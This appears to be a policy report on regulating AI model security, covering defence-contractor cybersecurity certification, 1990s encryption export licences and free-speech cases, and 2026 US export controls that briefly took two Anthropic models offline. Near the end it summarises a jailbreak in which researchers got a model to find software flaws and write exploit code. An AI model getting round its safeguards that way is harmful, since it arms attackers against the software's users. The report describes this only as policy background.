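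The auditors didn't choose the contractors in the 2019 audit at random, and 29 contractors are a tiny share of the total, so nobody can calculate from these audits how many contractors fell short overall. But the auditors kept finding the same basic weaknesses.

The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits assessors for the new system, had a similar experience with its own network. Its *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It explains that security staff who report a gap to their managers risk looking bad at their job. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but this explanation is plausible for any company, including an AI developer.

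### How the certification works

The Pentagon introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and cut it from five levels to three in 2021. The first two levels mostly check whether contractors follow rules that already applied to them.

| Level | What the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic ones | The company itself | Every year |
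| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company for some contracts, an outside firm for others | Every three years |
| 3 | CUI that state-backed hackers are most likely to target | The same 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors | Every three years |

The outside assessors are private firms, which the Cyber AB accredits under a contract with the Pentagon. Government assessors first check each firm's own network against the 110 requirements. ISACA, a professional association, certifies the individuals who carry out the assessments, and they also undergo a government background investigation that takes several months. Each assessment needs at least three certified individuals.

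The contractor chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, so CMMC has the same conflict of interest as audits of company accounts. One accredited firm, Lazarus Alliance, advertised "100% first-submission success" in *DoD CMMC Compliance Deadline Approaching*. The firm may prepare its clients well, but the slogan would also appeal to a contractor looking for a lenient assessor.

Under the programme's rule, a company that falls short of Level 2 can get a conditional certificate if it scores at least 80 percent and its gaps are in less important requirements. It then has 180 days to close them. Level 1 allows no gaps. A senior executive must affirm each year that the company still complies, or its status lapses, according to *About CMMC* by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

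### The penalty for a false statement

A contractor that knowingly misstates its security to get paid can be liable under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 (in 2023) for each false claim. Private citizens, including employees, can sue on the government's behalf.

In November 2026 two aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA while knowing they didn't meet the security requirements. For much of that time they allegedly lacked the written security plans that the rules require. They also allegedly submitted inaccurate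 assessments and stored sensitive engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure it was secure enough.

The government didn't have to show that anyone had stolen anything, which makes the law useful against careless companies that haven't yet suffered a theft. But the alleged violations lasted almost seven years, and the settlement came two years after they ended. The threat of a lawsuit may make executives more careful about what they sign, but it doesn't replace checking whether their companies meet the security requirements.

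### The suspension

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. The first began on November 10, 2025, and required self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The second was due to start exactly a year later and would have required outside assessments for many contracts involving CUI. Level 3 would have followed in 2027, and CMMC would have applied in full in 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC and the later phases. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* quotes the department as saying that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. In September, the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts. The 110 requirements, the self-assessments and the yearly affirmations still apply, and the government carries out a few assessments itself.

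A task force reviewed the programme and by late October had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The second phase was still on hold when a House subcommittee met for a hearing on November 18. So for now the Pentagon mostly relies on self-assessment again, although its inspector general had repeatedly found contractors falling short under that system.

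### Too few assessors

When it wrote the CMMC rule, the Pentagon estimated that more than 76,000 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment and about 1,500 would need Level 3. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted about 2,000 Level 2 certificates, a little over 110 assessor firms and just over 1,100 certified assessors.

If those assessors worked in teams of three, there would be about 370 teams. Renewing 76,000 certificates every three years means about 25,500 assessments a year, so each team would have to complete about 70 a year, or more than one a week. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts are calling for thousands of assessors instead of around 100. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, supports the suspension and says the shortage drives up prices.

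The Cyber AB replies that the number of assessors was growing and would have been sufficient by the end of 2028. It proposes smaller teams, and commercial background checks in place of slow government ones. It warns that assessor firms wouldn't survive another long pause in the programme. Those firms invested because the Pentagon had promised them a market. An AI regulator that wanted private auditors to train specialists would have to convince them that demand would last.

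### The cost to small firms

When the Pentagon suspended the programme, it cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Quotes can be much lower. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company says it was quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per person, to prepare, pay the assessor and fix any problems.

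If the Small Business Administration's two groups of companies are similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. The Cyber AB likewise argues that the largest expense is meeting the 110 requirements, which contractors have had to do for years. It adds that about 80 percent of assessor firms are small businesses that met the requirements themselves. But those firms specialise in security, so their success is limited evidence that a machine shop could do the same.

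Small contractors at the November hearing suggested cheaper ways to protect the information. The Pentagon could mark CUI more precisely, because companies now secure whole sets of documents when only a few need it. It could also provide secure online workspaces so suppliers wouldn't have to build their own. Sharing workspaces would also help security by leaving fewer copies to guard.

### Paperwork or security?

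Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September 2026 that "compliance doesn't equal security." She complained that an assessment only shows a company's defences on one day, and that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's machines running during a cyberattack (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

The Cyber AB agrees with some of this. When it prepared for its own assessment, it spent a lot of time writing documents in the wording assessors looked for, with little benefit to its security. It also points out that companies need a complete new assessment if they significantly change their networks, which discourages them from improving their security once they have a certificate.

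Even so, an assessor with a checklist would catch serious problems such as the missing multifactor authentication and unfixed software flaws that the inspector general's auditors found. The Cyber AB ranks both among the problems most worth fixing. A checklist is less useful against a skilled attacker who looks for mistakes in how a company has set up its defences. The Cyber AB therefore proposes adding break-in tests and continuous monitoring, but warns that small companies would need help paying for the tests.

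Davies acknowledged that the Pentagon still has to work out how to prove, without outside assessors, that contractors follow the rules. The Cyber AB thinks the government could never inspect so many companies itself.

### What would change for AI developers

The cost of an assessment would hardly matter to a frontier developer, since the Small Business Administration's figure of $593,800 is less than 1 percent of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A regulator would have perhaps a dozen companies to assess instead of 76,000, so government inspectors could visit all of them. It would need dozens rather than thousands of people who understand both AI data centres and the methods of foreign intelligence services, but it would still struggle to find them.

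It would be easier to define what AI companies must protect than it was for defence contractors. The Pentagon lost track of which contractors held controlled unclassified information (CUI), and contractors couldn't always tell which documents counted. An AI developer knows which files contain its model's weights. If a law also covered research secrets, it would again be hard to tell what counted.

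The 110 requirements would be far too weak on their own, since they are only part of RAND's SL3, which isn't meant to stop an attack by a state. CMMC's Level 3 adds requirements aimed at state-backed hackers, but RAND's SL4 goes much further. An assessor would also have to test the system by attacking it, as in the mock attacks on nuclear plants.

CMMC's deadlines are too long for model weights. A company with a conditional certificate has 180 days to close its gaps, but a thief with a fast connection could copy a large model in hours. An AI regulator could allow a delay for missing documents but require the developer to fix any weakness that would expose the weights before putting them on the system. A three-year certificate would also span several generations of models and data centres. The developer would need continuous monitoring and a quick, limited check after each major change, which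 the Cyber AB also recommends for contractors.

The Pentagon enforces CMMC mainly by withholding contracts, and the False Claims Act applies only to claims for government money. A developer that earned most of its revenue from businesses and consumers could refuse certification and give up its government contracts. To bind such a company, a legislature would have to require certification before a model is trained or released, and create a separate penalty for lying about security.

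## Encryption export licences in the 1990s and the free-speech objection

In the 1990s, an American who wanted to post strong encryption software on the internet needed a government licence. That requirement is the closest American precedent for licensing the publication of model weights. Courts doubted that it was constitutional, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of it, partly because strong encryption was already available abroad. If a government tried to license the publication of AI models, it would run into both problems.

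### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. A department official justified this by saying that if encryption spread, foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers could hide their messages from American intelligence. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the official's statement in its ruling on the licences, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

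In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, but the rules stayed strict. Posting a program online counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Other software was exempt if it was publicly available or foreign suppliers already offered it, but encryption software wasn't. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests."

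Companies could export weak encryption more easily than strong encryption. For years the usual limit for consumer software was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, spent eight days trying these values on spare computers until he found the key to a message from the Netscape browser. Each extra bit doubles the work, so finding one of the 128-bit keys used in Netscape's American version would have taken up to 3 × 10^26 times as long.

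In 2015, years after the export rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### How strong encryption spread anyway

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

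Exporting encryption code on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting the same code in a printed book did not. In 1997, volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning thousands of pages of its code from books that had been exported legally from the United States.

In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the export rules only sent customers to foreign competitors. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

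The White House announced in September 1999 that it would relax export controls on encryption, and new rules followed in January 2000. Companies could now export most consumer products with keys of any length after a one-time review. Anyone could post freely available source code if they told the government where to find it. The government's loss in the *Bernstein* appeal four months before the announcement may have contributed, but commercial and political pressure had been building for years.

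Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, companies must still submit certain products for review, and exports to embargoed countries are still banned. But for published source code, the government replaced the licence requirement with a notification requirement, and since 2021 it has required notification only for unusual kinds of encryption.

### Why a licence to publish code might be unconstitutional

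As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export the source code, a set of instructions in plain English, and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, and he wanted to show how easily someone could build encryption from a hash function. The code he submitted filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything by itself because it left out the hash function.

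In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Its argument had three premises.

1. **Code can be speech.** Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The panel found that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code is different because it can control a computer. The panel answered that expression doesn't lose its protection under the First Amendment just because it also has a function.
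2. **A licence to publish is a "prior restraint".** It lets an official stop speech before anyone hears it. American courts distrust this power because officials can hide their real reasons for a refusal, and because people who need a licence start to censor themselves. Ordinary permits don't count, even if a newspaper needs one to build a printing plant. The encryption licences did count, because they applied directly to scientific writing and gave officials almost unlimited discretion.
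3. **A prior restraint needs procedural safeguards.** In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films, the Supreme Court named three. The delay must be short and fixed, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the speech may be suppressed.

The encryption rules lacked the first two safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant who was refused a licence couldn't go to court. The panel therefore didn't decide whether the third safeguard applied.

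The government could have relied on an exception for publications that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but it didn't claim that publishing Snuffle would cause such damage.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that scholars sometimes use code to exchange ideas, but thought most people want encryption code to encrypt things. He saw exporting it as supplying a tool, and would have allowed Bernstein to challenge only how the rules applied to him.

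### What *Bernstein* and *Junger* left undecided

The panel's opinion has no legal force. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case with a larger panel, and the court's order withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein continued the case because he considered the new rules still too burdensome (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016).

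In 2003 the judge dismissed Bernstein's case without ruling on the rules, after the government promised not to enforce parts of them (McCullagh, 2003). She told him he could come back if he ever faced "a concrete threat of enforcement" (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003).

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic version containing the code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling still stands, but it binds only the federal courts in four states.

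*Junger* also left the government more room to regulate. The judges said that courts should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. Because the encryption rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the rules met this test.

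Neither court decided whether the First Amendment protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on software as speech. Later courts often sided with the government even when they treated code as speech. In 2001, for example, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Mark and Scher attribute such rulings to the government's interest in controlling what software does, rather than to agreement that software isn't speech.

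### Are model weights speech?

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Programmers can read and understand a few lines of source code, but even an expert can't read the billions of numbers in a model's weights. People share weights so that others can run the model, not to communicate with one another. Rozenshtein borrows an example from another scholar, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

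He considers the objection that scientific data can be just as unreadable as model weights and may still deserve protection. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not as a description of the world. He allows for two exceptions: someone might publish weights to protest regulation, or a restriction might prevent people from using a model at all. But most people use models through a company's service and don't need the weights.

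A related argument arose in 2024 over California's Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued that the bill restricted weights because of the dangerous things they enable, regardless of what they might express. Courts usually apply "intermediate scrutiny" to such rules, which means the government must show that the rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The three lawyers thought preventing mass casualties would easily qualify. A regulator that rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it would still fail this test.

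In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024), a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion. He separates the algorithms that run a language model from its weights. He regards the algorithms as instructions, which the government can regulate fairly freely, and the weights as data that represent a huge collection of human speech. He argues that the developer expresses a point of view by choosing what goes into that collection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expression.

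Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read weights directly. Nobody can read the pits on a CD either, and the First Amendment protects music that has no literal meaning. He would therefore apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest needs. He adds that national security laws sometimes pass this test.

Rozenshtein's argument fits ordinary releases better. A CD plays back what the musician recorded, but a language model can produce statements that its developer never thought of and would reject. *NetChoice* concerned companies that select which posts to show people, while someone who downloads weights doesn't see the training texts. Paradis's argument is much stronger against a law that controls which opinions developers train into a model, as China's rules do. A scientist who publishes a small model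 so that colleagues can study how it works would also have a better claim than a company releasing a product, because the *Bernstein* panel relied on how cryptographers used code.

A model's answers might be speech even if its weights aren't. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they shape a model's guardrails. A licensing authority could face this argument if it refused a model a licence because of the content of its answers.

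### Licensing with safeguards built in

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit found unprotected. That overstates the ruling, because the panel expressly took no position on object code. Mark and Scher then consider what would happen if a court did extend protection to AI models.

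Requiring a licence to release a model would be a prior restraint, but courts could accept it if the law set clear standards for approval, required prompt decisions, allowed review by a court, and made the government justify any refusal. Courts might not require these safeguards if the licence had nothing to do with the content of speech. But a regulator that tests whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon is judging text, so Mark and Scher expect that a court might apply strict scrutiny. They think a narrow rule could survive, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways of resolving disputes.

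Mark and Scher are less optimistic about classifying AI research as secret. In 1979 a court ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that the more speculative dangers of AI would justify such an order.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. This precaution would impose little burden. If a law followed *Freedman*, the regulator might have 60 days to refuse a release, and would then have to defend the refusal before a judge. The developer would benefit from the deadline even if weights turned out not to be speech. The government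 would have to show its evidence, but a judge could examine sensitive test results in private.

The safeguards would also answer a broader complaint about AI policy. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive branch can impose heavy sanctions on AI companies without a specific statute or fixed rules to limit it. The *Bernstein* panel raised the same objection to the encryption licences.

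### Which rules the objection affects

The dispute over weights mostly concerns publication.

| Rule | If weights aren't speech | If weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing certain weights | Usually allowed | Must pass strict or intermediate scrutiny |
| Licence before publishing weights | Usually allowed | Must pass the same scrutiny and probably needs the *Freedman* safeguards |
| Duty to guard unpublished weights against theft | Allowed | Very likely allowed |
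| Confidential audit of that security | Allowed | Very likely allowed |
| Duty to publish opinions about a model's risks | Could be compelled speech | Could be compelled speech |

A duty to prevent the theft of model weights doesn't restrict the speech of a developer that wants to keep them secret anyway. In that case, the duty resembles the building permit in the panel's example. But if it covered every model above a capability threshold, including models the developer wanted to publish, it would in effect ban publishing them. A legislature can avoid this by limiting the duty to weights the developer hasn't decided to release and covering publication in a separate provision. A duty to keep research techniques secret would be riskier, because it would restrict what scientists may tell one another.

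Audits raise a different free-speech question, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. That limit applies whether or not weights are speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A court would be less likely to object to a duty to disclose a plain fact, such as an audit's finding that 20 people can copy the weights, than to a duty to publish the developer's views on controversial risks.

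### When the same model is available abroad

American encryption licences couldn't stop a customer from buying a German product, and an American licence for weights likewise couldn't stop a foreign developer from releasing a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, developers around the world who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with a Chinese one.

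Casper and colleagues estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, so the gap needs to be measured separately for each danger that a licence is meant to address. If the United States refused to let a company publish a model in January and a foreign developer published an equally capable one in July, the refusal would have delayed public access to those capabilities by six months. That delay could be valuable if software companies used it to fix flaws that the model can find. Otherwise, the refusal would mainly move users to the foreign model.

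One person could write Snuffle, and hundreds of companies could build encryption products, but training a frontier model costs so much more that few developers can do it. If most of them came under similar rules, the delay could be longer than it was for encryption. But the governments concerned would have to agree on those rules, and China's leading developers currently gain users by publishing their models.

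Once a model's weights are public, export law can do little about the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For example, a government can restrict sales of the chips needed to run a large model, or exports of an unpublished, improved version. It can also require a licence before publication, or for foreigners' access to a closed model, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. But *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, points out that the American controls on weights announced in January 2025 exempted published ones.

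A government could instead forbid its own citizens to download foreign weights. This would be hard to enforce, and it would raise the question of whether users have a free-speech right to receive the weights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office for foreign communist mail before they could receive it. Rozenshtein also accepts that users may have a right to run models, even if nobody has a general right to distribute weights.

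### Should governments restrict open weights?

Supporters argue that open weights make AI cheaper and spread control over it. Any company with suitable servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and researchers can study the model without asking its developer. The Manhattan Institute adds that if American companies publish less, more of the world will build on Chinese models, which are subject to Beijing's censorship and which independent tests have found easier to misuse than American ones.

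The case for restriction is that publication is irreversible. If someone discovers a year later that a published model can help make a biological weapon, the developer can't withdraw it.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which organised the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, sells the chips that run them. Anthropic, which didn't sign, has never released an open-weight model. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026).

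The disagreement is smaller for any particular model, because it depends on what that model adds to what people can already download. If an equally capable model is already public, refusing a licence protects almost nobody and keeps a useful tool from people who obey the law. If tests show that a model would give many people a dangerous ability they can't get elsewhere, even a delay of a few months could prevent serious harm. The Manhattan Institute accepts part of this and proposes that leading developers publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

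A licence requirement that applied only to publishing models with such an added danger would also be the easiest to defend in court. The government could identify a specific harm and show that refusing a licence would reduce it, as *Junger* requires. It would have to review each refusal regularly, because the justification disappears once someone abroad publishes an equivalent model.

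## American control of model releases through export law, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026 the US government had used export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline for almost three weeks, and had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model simply by asking. Congress had still not passed a law requiring a licence to train or release an AI model.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, limiting the number that companies could export to many countries. It also added model weights to the Commerce Department's export control list for the first time, as entry 4E091.

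The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad unless an exemption applied. There were three main exemptions:

- Published weights were exempt, so the rule didn't restrict open-weight models.
- The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because controlling them would protect nothing that foreigners couldn't already download.
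- Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive weights at most foreign sites without a licence, but only if the place where they stored them met the rule's security standards.

The last exemption made permission depend on security, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nuclear plants. But the rule covered only exports, so a developer that kept its weights in California had no new duty to guard them. The rule also did not restrict ordinary use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it controlled weights rather than models.

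Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The security standards for weights therefore never came into use, and there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. Because of the withdrawal, the control list also had no entry for model weights when the administration wanted to restrict a model a year later.

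### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and organisations that defend important software. The government responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which asks for 30 days of access to new models. President Trump had rejected a draft in May that asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier draft would have made government review mandatory.

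Section 1 of The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a policy of working with companies and avoiding burdensome regulation. Section 2 tells agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software flaws together. Section 3 deals with new models and gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to do the following:

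- **3(a), the benchmark.** Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
- **3(b)(i), the question.** Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
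- **3(b)(ii), the access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets, including against insiders.
- **3(b)(iii), the partners.** The developer and the government choose together which organisations get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their systems first.
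- **3(c), the limit.** Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing AI models.

Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which someone uses AI to break into computers. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which comes before its public release. Many summaries instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. If a company planned to give its partners a model on March 1, the government could have it from January 30, and the public would get it some time after March 1.

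The order also covers only hacking ability, so it wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking. It doesn't set a safety standard for covered models or let the NSA block their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. It adds that the model details agencies collect could attract attackers. The order imposes no security duties on developers, but a presidential memorandum three days later directed the NSA and other agencies to help companies secure their data centres.

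Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the public also can't comment on the criteria, as it normally could on a federal standard. The firm predicted that a voluntary framework could become an expectation, with informal pressure on any company that stayed out. But in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the design as voluntary and phased.

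Section 3(c) limits what agencies can do under section 3, but it doesn't stop them from requiring permission under a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for requests related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a less capable model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Some accounts, including Mondaq (2026), call the April model Mythos 5, but that model was Mythos Preview.

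At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

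Mondaq reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick didn't explain in the letter what the danger was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

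Anthropic argued that this was no reason to recall a model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, even its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but if its findings are right, the suspension kept little from attackers, who could have used the other models, including Kimi, which an American export letter could not restrict.

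Much less evidence comes from the government. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department in charge of export controls. In July he answered questions from a House committee. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny this, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. He credited the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with that kind of assessment. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but outsiders can't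 tell what CAISI had found by June 12.

Anthropic had also given the government a preview of Fable 5, and government testers were among those who tried to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic received the letter despite this cooperation, which is much like what the government asks of companies in Section 3 of the executive order.

### How access came back

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, in which he credited Anthropic with "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government had concluded that suitable safeguards were in place to keep Mythos 5 from the wrong people, and Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to organisations named in an annex. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, the version with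 more safeguards, stayed offline because the letter didn't mention an exemption for it.

On June 30 the department lifted the requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models and to work with the government.

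| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts named users of Mythos 5. OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |
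| July 8 | Axios reports that GPT-5.6 has government clearance for a broad launch |
| August 1 | Deadline for the framework under the executive order |

The June 30 letter removed the licence requirement for both models, although S&P Global calls the reversal partial. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to a paragraph quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The exact commitments are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is keeping them.

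Anthropic has described some of its changes. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These promises could be useful, but the company made them while its main product was offline, and another developer wouldn't know whether it had to match them.

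### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia about sales to China. According to Mayer Brown, he relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

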